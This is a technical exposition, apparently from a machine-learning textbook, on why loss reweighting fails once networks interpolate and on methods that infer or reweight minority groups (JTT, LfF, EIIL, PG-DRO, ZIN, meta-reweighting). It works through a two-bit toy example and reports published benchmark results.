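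## Why weights can lose their effect in networks that fit all their training data

Group weights matter only when a model has to trade errors on some examples against errors on others. In the two-bit example, every combination of bits occurs with both labels, so no function of the bits can fit all the data, and the weights determine the best compromise. A large network trained on photographs faces no such trade-off, because every image is different and the network has enough parameters to learn each label. Once it fits every training example (*interpolation*), the loss is close to zero in every group, so multiplying it by a weight of 0.59 or 3.33 makes almost no difference.

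With any positive weights, the lowest possible loss is zero, and many different functions reach or approach it. These functions agree on the training examples but can disagree on new ones. The training algorithm determines which one the network learns, and its tendency to favour some over others is its *implicit bias*. Weights can help only if they change which function the network learns.

### Two separable points

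Suppose we fit a logistic regression to two points, a negative example at x = −1 and a positive one at x = 3. The model's score is wx + b, and its decision boundary is where the score is zero. Any boundary between the two points classifies both correctly. Scaling up w and b then reduces the loss further, but never to zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the size of the scores.

When an example has a large score m of the correct sign, its logistic loss is about e^(−m). A weight of 10 turns this into 10e^(−m), or about e^(−(m − 2.3)), which has the same effect as subtracting 2.3 from the score. This shift is large when scores are around 5, but it becomes negligible as they grow.

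The table shows where the boundary lies at several stages of training. Training starts from w = b = 0, takes very small steps, and uses the exponential loss e^(−m), which the logistic loss approaches for large scores.

| Weights (negative : positive) | At the start | Negative point's score is −5 | Negative point's score is −50 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 : 1 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1 |
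| 1 : 1 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1 : 10 | −0.29 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 1 |

The boundary converges to the midpoint, x = 1, whatever the weights, but extremely slowly. Reaching a score of −50 would take more than 10²⁰ steps at a learning rate of 1, and the three boundaries would still differ at that point.

The midpoint is an instance of a general result. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that a linear classifier trained by plain gradient descent converges in direction to the *maximum-margin* solution, the coefficient vector w that minimises ‖w‖² subject to y(w · x) ≥ 1 for every training example. This holds from any starting point if the data are linearly separable, the step size is small enough, and the loss is smooth and decreasing with an exponential tail, as the logistic loss is. Other optimisers, such as Adam, can have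 a different limit.

After t steps, the distance from this limit is typically proportional to 1/log t, while the training loss falls much faster, as 1/t. Convergence to the limit is even slower for a small class of datasets that includes the two-point example.

The maximum-margin solution does not depend on the example weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and that copies of a point do not move the boundary that lies farthest from all the points.

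Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that the limit is the same for any positive, bounded weights. The weights still affect how quickly training approaches that limit, and larger weights on the examples nearest the boundary can speed up training. If part of the data is not separable, the weights continue to affect the solution for that part.

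### Memorisation in the two-bit example

Weights also lose their effect in the two-bit example if the model can memorise the data. Suppose each of 10,000 examples from the pooled environments gets an extra input that is 1 for that example and 0 for all others. A linear model with squared loss can then fit every label by using the extra inputs to correct the errors left by the two bits. For a new example, all the extra inputs are 0, so the prediction depends only on the coefficients of X1 and X2.

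When a linear model's coefficients start at zero, each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to them. Sample weights change only the multiples. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination of them fits all the labels. Training therefore ends at the same model as ERM whenever the training loss goes to zero, even if the weights change at every step, as they do in group DRO.

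Of all the models that fit the data, this one has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. In the example, the coefficient of each extra input equals the error that the two bits leave on its training example, so minimising the sum of squares amounts to minimising the *unweighted* squared error of the two bits. The result is very close to 0.29 × X1 + 0.60 × X2, the original ERM predictor, and its worst-group accuracy on new examples is zero. Without the extra inputs, the same group weights gave 0.5 × X1.

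Zhai and colleagues checked their theorem on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, with a linear model of 784 coefficients. ERM, fixed sample weights and group DRO all converged to the same coefficients. A second theorem extends the result to very wide, fully connected networks trained with squared loss, if the sample weights settle at positive values. At any test input, the difference between the reweighted network's output and ERM's shrinks to zero as the width grows.

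Such wide networks behave almost like linear models with fixed features, so the theorem may not describe networks that learn new features during training. The theorem also assumes training without early stopping. With the logistic loss and no regularisation, the result covers only linear models, because a network's parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation no longer holds. The final model can still depend on the starting point, so Zhai and colleagues suggest better pretraining as one way to improve robustness.

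### Experiments with class weights

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gave the first systematic evidence that weights lose their effect in real networks. Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this share had no clear relation to the weights.

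The differently weighted networks also usually agreed on individual images. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs for each of 17 weightings, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed on the label of a test image. Runs that differed only in their random seed agreed 78% of the time. Majority voting raises the first figure, but the weights seem to have mattered no more than the seed. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not restore the weights' effect, since the network could fit the wrong labels too.

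The results for BERT were similar but took longer to appear. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned it to recognise paraphrases, the models trained with the most extreme weights needed over 100 passes over the training data to settle. Fine-tuning usually runs for three or four, so weights may well have an effect in ordinary use.

An L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of squared parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton think the penalty keeps the parameters from growing as large as the maximum-margin limit requires. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit the size of the parameters and did not restore the weights' effect. In a residual network, the weights still mattered after 1,000 passes, but only with batch normalisation, and the reason is unclear. Removing examples of one class clearly changed the predictions, and weighting the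 loss did not undo the change.

### Larger models and minority groups

These experiments weighted classes, not groups defined by a spurious feature. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) weighted such groups in inverse proportion to their size and trained models of increasing size. On CelebA, their smallest network did not fit all the training data and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to fit all the data had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on random combinations of a pretrained network's features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations, compared with at least 42.4% for models that fitted all the data.

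Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to the number of examples a model must memorise. In the 10,000 two-bit examples, a model that follows X2 has 1,500 errors to memorise, compared with 2,500 if it follows X1. Weights do not change these counts, so a model biased towards less memorisation will still rely on X2.

Subsampling does change them. The smallest groups have 750 examples each, so balancing the groups discards 7,000 examples and leaves 3,000. X2 is wrong for 1,500 of these and X1 for 750. The memorising linear model now converges to 0.5 × X1. The theorem of Zhai and colleagues does not apply to subsampling because discarding an example gives it a weight of zero, so the model no longer has to fit it.

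Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear model with one stable feature, one spurious feature and many noise features that the model can use to memorise training examples. They proved that if the majority groups make up at least 99.95% of the data and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the stable one, the worst-group error is at least two thirds once there are enough noise features. Without noise features, the reweighted model can have a worst-group error below one quarter.

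The imbalance in the theorem is extreme, but simulations with a majority share of 90% gave similar results. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the worst-group error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. Larger models did worse on the worst group only when the groups differed in size and the spurious features carried information. When either condition was missing, larger models did better.

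On CelebA, subsampling kept 3.4% of the training images and reduced a large network's worst-group error to 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small reweighted network's 11.3%. Idrissi and colleagues, however, found that sampling every group at the same rate worked about as well as discarding examples. This is probably because they chose the training settings by worst-group accuracy, which favours networks whose training stops before the weights lose their effect.

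More recent work on text also supports balancing the data. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which the relation between a text's source and its label changes at test time. For example, one hospital's notes may mention drug abuse more often in the training data than in the test data. Tan and colleagues report that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remains a strong baseline against a range of invariant and robust methods.

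Removing the correlation can increase test loss if the correlation persists in the test data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for ERM between reliance on a spurious feature and loss on ordinary test data.

### Restoring the effect of weights

Stopping early works because a model usually learns shared features before it memorises individual examples. In the memorising two-bit model, all 10,000 examples help train the coefficients of X1 and X2, but only one example trains the coefficient of each extra input. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the usual group weights, the model reaches 0.5 × X1 after about 100 steps. Memorising the remaining errors takes several hundred thousand steps, during which the predictor drifts back to the ERM solution. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) also studies why early stopping works, using a model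 that treats a network's features as free variables.

Regularisation works by penalising memorisation. Suppose training minimises the weighted sum of squared errors plus μ times the sum of squared coefficients. If an example has weight q, the optimal coefficient on its extra input reduces its effective weight to qμ/(q + μ). This is close to q when μ is large, but when μ is small it is close to μ for every example, so the weights have almost no effect.

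The group weights of 3.33 and 0.59 make each minority example count 5.7 times as much as a majority example. After allowing for memorisation, the ratio is 5.5 at μ = 100, 2.1 at μ = 1 and 1.01 at μ = 0.01. At μ = 0.01, the extra inputs remove more than 98% of each error that the bits leave. Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for wide networks. If the regularised model's training loss is below ε, its outputs differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most an amount proportional to √ε. A penalty therefore cannot make the weights effective unless it noticeably raises the training loss.

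Limiting the number of trainable parameters is another way to prevent interpolation. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weighting when only the last layer of a network is retrained and there are more examples than trainable parameters.

Wang and colleagues keep the large model but change the loss. When the score m is large, their loss falls as 1/m^α, where α is a positive constant, rather than as e^(−m). With α = 1, multiplying the loss by 10 is like dividing the score by 10, which matters however large the scores become. In the two-point example, the boundary then approaches 0.39 with equal weights, 0.78 with ten times the weight on the negative point, and −0.02 with ten times the weight on the positive point.

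For a linear problem with classes of unequal size, Wang and colleagues prove that the error of a classifier trained with this loss can go to zero as the data grow, while the maximum-margin classifier's error stays at 1/8 or more. In the proof, they weight the rare class by roughly the cube of the imbalance ratio, so a 10:1 imbalance gives a weight of about 1,000.

Another change to the loss is to require larger margins on small groups. Multiplying the scores inside the loss by a group-specific factor changes the limiting boundary. For instance, halving the positive point's score moves the boundary from 1 to 1/3. Adding a constant to the scores does not change the limit, because the constant's effect disappears as the scores grow, as a weight's does. The vector-scaling loss combines both adjustments.

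Wang and colleagues compared these methods on 2% of the CelebA training set, training every network until it fitted all the data. The table shows mean test accuracy (%) over ten runs, on a test set with equal numbers of images from each group.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.6 | 43.1 |
| Cross-entropy with group weights | 79.3 | 43.1 |
| Vector-scaling loss | 82.6 | 51.3 |
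| Heavier-tailed loss with group weights | 82.4 | 53.3 |
| Cross-entropy with group DRO | 84.8 | 60.4 |
| Heavier-tailed loss with group DRO | 86.7 | 66.5 |
| Cross-entropy with subsampling | 82.3 | 72.1 |

With cross-entropy, group weights made no difference to the worst group, as the theory predicts. The heavier-tailed loss gained ten points. Subsampling did best on the worst group, even though the smallest group had only 33 images, which left a balanced training set of only 132. But its standard error was 8.6 points, so its lead over the heavier-tailed loss with group DRO is uncertain. Group DRO improved on plain cross-entropy by 17 points, even though its networks also fitted all the data. The theorems describe simpler models in the limit of very long training, and these networks trained for a limited time.

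Early stopping was simpler and at least as effective for overall accuracy. It raised the accuracy of weighted cross-entropy from 79.3% to 84.9%. In the same comparison, the heavier-tailed loss with squared weights reached 85.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a second dataset, with unequal numbers of cats and dogs, the heavier-tailed loss was significantly better with early stopping as well. The heavier-tailed loss is most useful when the network has to fit all its training data.

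### The same weakness in invariance penalties

Interpolation also disables the IRMv1 penalty. With squared loss, the gradient in the penalty is the average of f(f − Y) in each environment. If f equals Y on every training example, this gradient is zero in every environment, whichever features the network uses.

With the logistic loss, the gradient never reaches zero, but it shrinks almost as fast as the loss. If every training example has a score of size m with the correct sign, the gradient has size m/(1 + e^m). At the penalty weight of 91,257 from the Colored MNIST experiments, the penalty in each environment is about 102 when m = 5, 0.019 when m = 10 and 10⁻¹⁰ when m = 20. A network that fits all its training data can therefore make the penalty negligible by becoming more confident, while still relying on the spurious feature.

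A larger penalty weight does not solve the problem. In the memorising two-bit model, the gradient of the penalty is also a combination of the training inputs, so if training starts from zero and fits every label, it reaches the same ERM-like predictor for any penalty weight. The V-REx penalty is also zero for any predictor that fits all the training data, because the loss in every environment is then zero. The same is true of the Fishr penalty, because each example's gradient vanishes with its error.

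The original Colored MNIST result is consistent with this, because the IRM network was only 70.8% accurate on its training data and so was far from fitting all of it. As with group weights, the penalty can work if early stopping or strong regularisation keeps the network from memorising the labels.

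## Finding the groups when nobody has labelled them

Group weights, subsampling and group DRO all need the spurious feature labelled for every training example. In the two-bit example, we can find the minority group without knowing what the spurious bit X2 is, because the ERM predictor follows X2 and misclassifies exactly the minority examples.

### Learning from Failure

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) examined when networks pick up a spurious feature. They trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour nearly always matched the digit. A network trained to recognise the digit was 50.3% accurate on test data where digit and colour were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the link. A network trained to recognise the colour instead was 99.97% accurate. The correlation did harm only when the spurious feature was easier to learn than the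 intended one. In those cases, the loss on majority examples soon fell to almost zero, while the loss on minority examples rose at first and fell later.

Their method, Learning from Failure (LfF), uses this delay. It takes only inputs and labels, and trains two networks side by side. For each batch of data it does the following:

1. Update the *biased* network with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a hyperparameter between 0 and 1.
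2. Give each example the weight B/(B + D), where B and D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the *debiased* network.
3. Update the debiased network with the weighted cross-entropy.

The debiased network is the output. The loss in step 1 multiplies the usual cross-entropy gradient by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%, so the biased network's training emphasizes examples it already gets right. In step 2, if the debiased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the example's weight is 0.07 when the biased network gives that label a probability of 0.95, and 0.77 when it gives it 0.1.

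When 99.5% of the training digits had the matching colour, LfF raised accuracy on the uncorrelated test data from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which had the colour labels, reached 59.7%.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replaced the two interacting networks with two ordinary training runs. Just Train Twice (JTT) has four steps:

1. Train a first model with ERM for T epochs (passes through the data).
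2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies in an *error set*.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ_up times and every other example once.
4. Train the final model on this set with ERM.

The first model has to train long enough to learn the spurious feature but stop before it memorises the exceptions, because memorising them would leave the error set empty. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well with T between 40 and 60 epochs and worse outside that range.

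In the two-bit example, the error set is the 15% of examples on which X2 is wrong. With λ_up = 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, these examples have the same total weight as the other 85%, and the final model is 0.5 × X1, as with exact group weights. For any factor between 1.9 and 17, the prediction has the same sign as X1. Below 1.9 it still has the same sign as X2, and above 17 it has the opposite sign to X2.

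### Imperfect detection

On real data, the first model also gets some majority examples wrong and some minority examples right. Suppose that 100 of 5,000 training examples belong to the minority, and that the error set contains 80 of these and 80 majority examples. The error set's *recall*, the share of minority examples that it contains, is 80/100 = 80%. Its *precision*, the share of its examples that belong to the minority, is 80/160 = 50%. The next table gives the composition of the new training set for several values of λ_up.

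| λ_up | Flagged minority | Missed minority | Flagged majority | Other majority | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 4,820 | 2.0% |
| 20 | 1,600 | 20 | 1,600 | 4,820 | 20.1% |
| 50 | 4,000 | 20 | 4,000 | 4,820 | 31.3% |
| 100 | 8,000 | 20 | 8,000 | 4,820 | 38.5% |

As λ_up grows, the minority share approaches the precision, 50%. At λ_up = 50, it is already 16 times its original value. But the 20 missed examples lose influence, falling from 0.4% to 0.16% of the training set, and the 80 false positives make up 31% of the training set.

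Liu and colleagues measured recall and precision for the group on which ERM was least accurate.

| Dataset | Share of training data (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2 | 87.5 | 19.1 |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 94.7 | 9.4 |
| MultiNLI | 1.0 | 67.1 | 2.2 |
| CivilComments | 0.9 | 96.9 | 7.8 |

Precision is low partly because the error set contains other groups that also need more weight. Judging by Liu and colleagues' figures, about 53% of the error set on Waterbirds consisted of waterbirds on water, a majority group. They suspect that the first model does poorly on waterbirds in general, since only 23% of the training images show them. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each example in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. JTT therefore seems to work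 by changing the proportions of the groups, and the choice of images within each group matters little.

### Environment inference

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use a first model to create environments instead of weights. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to *maximise* the reference model's IRMv1 penalty.
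3. Train a new model on the inferred environments with IRM, group DRO or a similar method.

Step 2 reverses IRM by holding the predictor fixed and searching for the environments in which its penalty is largest.

In the two-bit example, each data point contributes f(f − Y) to the gradient in the penalty. For outputs between −1 and +1, this contribution is negative when the prediction has the correct sign and positive when it does not. Contributions of opposite sign would partly cancel within one environment, so the search separates the correct predictions from the errors. On the resulting environments, the ERM predictor's penalty is 0.54, about 150 times its value of 0.0036 on the original pair. X2 is always right in one environment and always wrong in the other, while X1 is wrong 25% of the time in both, so IRM keeps X1.

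On Colored MNIST, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM. So inferred environments can be more useful than recorded ones, because they differ more from each other.

EIIL's result depends on what the reference model has learned. Creager and colleagues repeated the experiment with less label noise. With fewer than 10% of the labels flipped, the digit's shape predicts the training labels better than its colour does, so ERM learned the shape and did well, but EIIL failed. When they supplied a hand-coded reference model that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

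JTT has the same weakness. In the altered two-bit problem, where X1 is wrong 10% of the time and X2 22.5% on average, ERM follows X1, so the error set contains the examples on which the stable bit is wrong. Once λ_up exceeds 2.6, X1 is less reliable than X2 in the new training set, and the final model follows X2 whenever the two disagree.

*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) alternates between updating the environments and updating the invariant model, so the split does not depend on one frozen reference model. Creager and colleagues also tried joint training but found no benefit.

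### The hardest fraction of examples

Robust optimisation can work without group labels or a first model. One version minimises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest loss. If α is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, CVaR is at least as high as any group's average loss, so keeping it low keeps every group's average loss low, however one defines the groups.

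This protection can be too broad to be useful. In the two-bit example, each minority group holds 7.5% of the data, but with α = 7.5% the best predictor always outputs zero. A subset with equal numbers of positive and negative labels for every pair of input values can hold up to 30% of the data. No predictor has a loss below 0.5 on such a subset, so nothing beats always predicting zero for any α up to 30%. A larger α does not lead to the stable rule either, because when the bits disagree, the best output is then zero or has the sign of X2.

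The hardest fraction also changes as the model changes. In Liu and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of that fraction at different points in training, but 19% of JTT's fixed error set. When they recomputed the error set every ten epochs, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%.

### Group labels in the validation data

LfF, JTT and CVaR optimisation fit the model without group labels, but their published results depend on using group labels to choose the settings. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing these settings. The figures are worst-group test accuracies in per cent.

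| Method | Waterbirds, settings chosen by average accuracy | Waterbirds, by worst group | CelebA, by average accuracy | CelebA, by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Few labels are enough for this purpose. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, but only 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with 993 labelled images.

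The same labels also improve ERM. Liu and colleagues report worst-group accuracies for ERM of 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, but Idrissi and colleagues obtained 85.5% and 79.7% with a wider search over settings. These results are within about 1.5 points of JTT's, so much of JTT's apparent gain on the two image datasets may come from uneven tuning, which affects many comparisons in this field. On MultiNLI, JTT's 72.6% is still five points above Idrissi and colleagues' ERM result.

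### Predicting groups from a few labels

Anyone who has labelled validation data can also train a classifier on it to predict the spurious feature. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, do this and keep the classifier's uncertainty. Their method, PG-DRO, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the small labelled set to predict the spurious feature, such as the background.
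2. Use it to estimate, for every training example i, the probability Q_ig that the example belongs to group g.
3. Run group DRO with the group losses Σ Q_ig ℓ_i / Σ Q_ig, where ℓ_i is the loss on example i and both sums run over all examples. The size adjustment C/√n_g remains, with the sum of the probabilities in place of n_g.

A landbird on a beach might count as 0.6 of a landbird on land and 0.4 of a landbird on water. If every probability is 0 or 1, the method reduces to group DRO.

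On CelebA, PG-DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% with group labels for 5% of the validation data, or 988 images. Group DRO reached 88.7% with labels for all 182,637 training and validation images. Its standard deviation was 1.5 points, so the two are about equal in accuracy, and the more important difference is that PG-DRO needed far fewer labels. With the same 988 labels and hard group assignments, group DRO reached 87.5%.

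Ghosal and Li compare the worst-group accuracies (in per cent) of different methods, taking several of the figures from earlier publications. SSA is an earlier method that also predicts groups but assigns each example to only one group.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 63.2 | 47.2 | 66.4 | 58.4 |
| CVaR | Validation: settings | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
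| LfF | Validation: settings | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| EIIL | Validation: settings | 78.7 | 83.3 | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| JTT | Validation: settings | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| SSA | Validation: group classifier and settings | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| PG-DRO | Validation: group classifier and settings | 91.0 | 90.0 | 78.9 | 73.6 |
| Group DRO | All training and validation data | 90.7 | 88.7 | 77.5 | 69.1 |

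Methods that learn to predict the groups do better than those that infer them from a model's errors, because a group classifier is trained to predict the spurious feature, while a model can misclassify examples for several reasons.

Ghosal and Li also tried a zero-shot classifier, which needs no labelled examples but requires someone to name the feature. It gave 89.4% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA.

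### Proposals from 2026

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, form environments from the network's features. After a few epochs of ERM, they average each class's features into a prototype. They then score every example by how much more similar its features are to its own class's prototype than to the other class's. They split the data at the median score into two environments and continue training with the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties. Finally, they refit the last layer on validation data with group labels.

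ProME reached worst-group accuracies of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. The inferred environments may contribute little to these results. Minority examples make up 5% of the Waterbirds training set, so even a score that put all of them in the lower half would leave that half 90% majority examples. In a comparison of four variants on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before the last layer was refitted, but only from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. The variant with no invariance penalty reached 90.7% after refitting.

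Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for minority examples after training has finished, when the loss no longer separates them from the rest. Kumar reasons that a network classifies majority examples by a shared rule but memorises the exceptions one by one, so its predictions on the exceptions are fragile. The test blurs each training image and flags it if the predicted class changes. In Waterbirds, the test flagged about 70% of each minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Overall, recall was 70.4% and precision was 36.6%.

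Kumar then divides each class into flagged and unflagged images and samples the four resulting sets equally often. By these figures, waterbirds on land rise from 1.2% of the training examples to about 13%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while using the true groups gave 85.8%. The method needs no group labels and no stopping time for the first model, but it was tested on only one dataset, with one random seed and one strength of blur. The ERM baseline is also far below the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues reached by tuning with group labels.

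### Hard and mislabelled examples

Models also make errors on examples that are difficult or mislabelled. Nam and colleagues compare minority examples to examples with random labels, since networks learn both late. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share of JTT's error set was about twice its share of the training data, but almost 98% of the error set belonged to other groups.

Wrong labels can do the most damage. If all 80 false positives in the example with 5,000 training points had wrong labels, setting λ_up to 50 would raise their share of the training set from 1.6% to 31%. Colored MNIST does not test for this, even though a quarter of its labels are wrong, because its colours follow the final label. A model that relies on colour therefore gets the mislabelled digits right as often as the others.

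Kumar replies that giving extra weight to a majority example does little harm. This is plausible for correctly labelled examples, and Liu and colleagues' experiment with swapped examples supports it, but the argument does not cover wrong labels. Validation data with clean labels offer some protection, because a model trained with a large λ_up will score badly on them if the error set is mostly noise. Setting λ_up to 1 turns JTT back into ERM.

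Even true group labels would not remove the problem. A waterbird on water that is mislabelled "landbird" counts as a landbird on water, so it receives the high weight of a minority group. If 2% of the 4,900 majority examples were mislabelled, there would be 98 such cases, about as many as there are real minority examples.

### Two explanations for the same data

A more fundamental objection is that pooled data do not reveal which feature is stable. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show this with the same numbers as the two-bit example. Two different pairs of environments, mixed in equal parts, produce identical data:

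| | X1 wrong | X2 wrong | Stable bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 25% in both | 10% and 20% | X1 |
| Second pair | 20% and 30% | 15% in both | X2 |

In both cases, X1 is wrong 25% of the time overall and X2 15%, and each combination of bits and label is as common in one case as in the other. An algorithm that sees only inputs and labels must treat the two cases alike, so it will use the wrong feature in at least one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such mixture, another process with different stable features generates the same distribution.

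They tested this on MCOLOR, a second version of Colored MNIST in which colour is the stable feature and shape is the spurious one. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the stable feature only | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

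EIIL treats whatever ERM has learned as spurious, which is correct for the first dataset but not the second. Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did well on both.

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) extends the impossibility result to graph data, such as molecules. It finds that two methods for inferring environments in such data do worse than ERM. To get around the impossibility result, the paper assumes that the relative strength of the stable and spurious correlations is consistent across environments.

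Error-based methods instead assume that a network learns the spurious feature first. Simplicity bias makes this reasonable for backgrounds and colours, but the assumption does not hold for MCOLOR. Another option is to use validation data with group labels, which identify the spurious feature. In practice, most of the methods above rely on both.

Lin and colleagues' solution is to use additional information about each example, such as when or where a photograph was taken. Their method, ZIN, learns a function that assigns examples to environments from this information alone. For a given split into environments, the penalty measures how much lower the loss would be if each environment had its own classifier. ZIN looks for the split with the largest penalty and for features that keep the penalty low even for that split.

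Given some technical assumptions, ZIN can identify the stable features if and only if two conditions hold. First, once the stable features are known, no split that ZIN can form gives further information about the label. Second, for each spurious feature, at least one of these splits changes the feature's relation to the label. EIIL breaks the first condition because it can assign each example to any environment. For instance, it could put all the positive labels in one environment and all the negative ones in the other, which would make even a stable feature look unstable.

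Lin and colleagues tested ZIN on recognising smiles in CelebA, with gender as the spurious feature. They withheld gender but supplied up to seven other attributes, such as youth and eyeglasses. Worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% for ERM and 50.5% for EIIL. ZIN reached 47.6% with one attribute, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM with environments based on gender reached 75.0%. One of the seven attributes was high cheekbones, which arguably depends on smiling, so the first condition may not hold exactly.

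In one test, models trained on satellite data from other continents classified land cover in Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% when it used location to form the environments, compared with 58.3% for ERM and 64.8% for EIIL. It reached only 62.5% with climate variables, which Lin and colleagues attribute to climate itself helping to predict land cover.

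## Learning a weight for each example during training

Group DRO gives an example more weight when its group has a high loss, and JTT does so when an earlier model misclassified it. A more direct approach is to test whether extra weight on an example would improve the model's performance on a small set of trusted data.

### A two-level problem

The trusted set needs correct labels and, when the problem is a spurious correlation, equal numbers of examples from each group. It is usually too small to train a network on but large enough to evaluate one. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) describes learning the weights as two nested problems. Let wᵢ be the weight of training example i and ℓᵢ its loss.

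- Inner problem: find the model parameters θ*(w) that minimise Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ).
- Outer problem: find the non-negative weights w for which θ*(w) has the lowest loss on the trusted set.

The inner problem is ordinary weighted training. The outer problem treats the weights as hyperparameters, one for each training example. Solving the outer problem exactly would require a complete training run for every change to the weights.

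### The one-step rule

Ren and colleagues avoid this cost by looking only one training step ahead. Let gᵢ be the gradient of example i's loss at the current parameters θ, and h the gradient of the trusted loss L. A weighted step with learning rate α moves the parameters to θ − α Σ wᵢgᵢ. If the step is small, the trusted loss changes by approximately

−α Σ wᵢ (h · gᵢ).

Giving example i a positive weight therefore lowers the trusted loss if h · gᵢ is positive, meaning the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. The rule makes wᵢ proportional to h · gᵢ when this product is positive and sets wᵢ to zero otherwise, then rescales the weights in each batch to sum to 1.

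The two-bit example shows the rule at work. Let the predictor be aX1 + bX2, starting from the ERM solution, a = 0.291 and b = 0.598. With half the squared error as the loss, one example's gradient with respect to (a, b) is (f − Y) × (X1, X2). Take two training examples with positive labels:

- In a majority example, both bits are +1. The prediction is 0.889 and the gradient is (−0.111, −0.111).
- In a minority example, X1 is +1 and X2 is −1. The prediction is −0.308 and the gradient is (−1.308, 1.308).

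In a group-balanced trusted set, X2 carries no information about the label. The trusted gradient is (a − 0.5, b), or (−0.209, 0.598). Its dot product is 0.023 − 0.066 = −0.043 with the majority gradient and 0.274 + 0.782 = 1.056 with the minority gradient, so the minority example gets all the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step changes the coefficients to 0.421 and 0.468 and lowers the trusted loss from 0.576 to 0.487. Equal weights would have lowered it only to 0.530.

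Training on all the data continues until the trusted gradient is zero, which happens only at 0.5 × X1. Ren and colleagues prove more generally that the trusted loss never rises if the learning rate is small enough and every step uses the whole trusted set. The method takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

The experiments tested class imbalance and wrong labels, not spurious features. One task was to tell handwritten fours from nines when nines were 200 times as common. With ten trusted images, the error rate was only about two percentage points higher than with balanced data.

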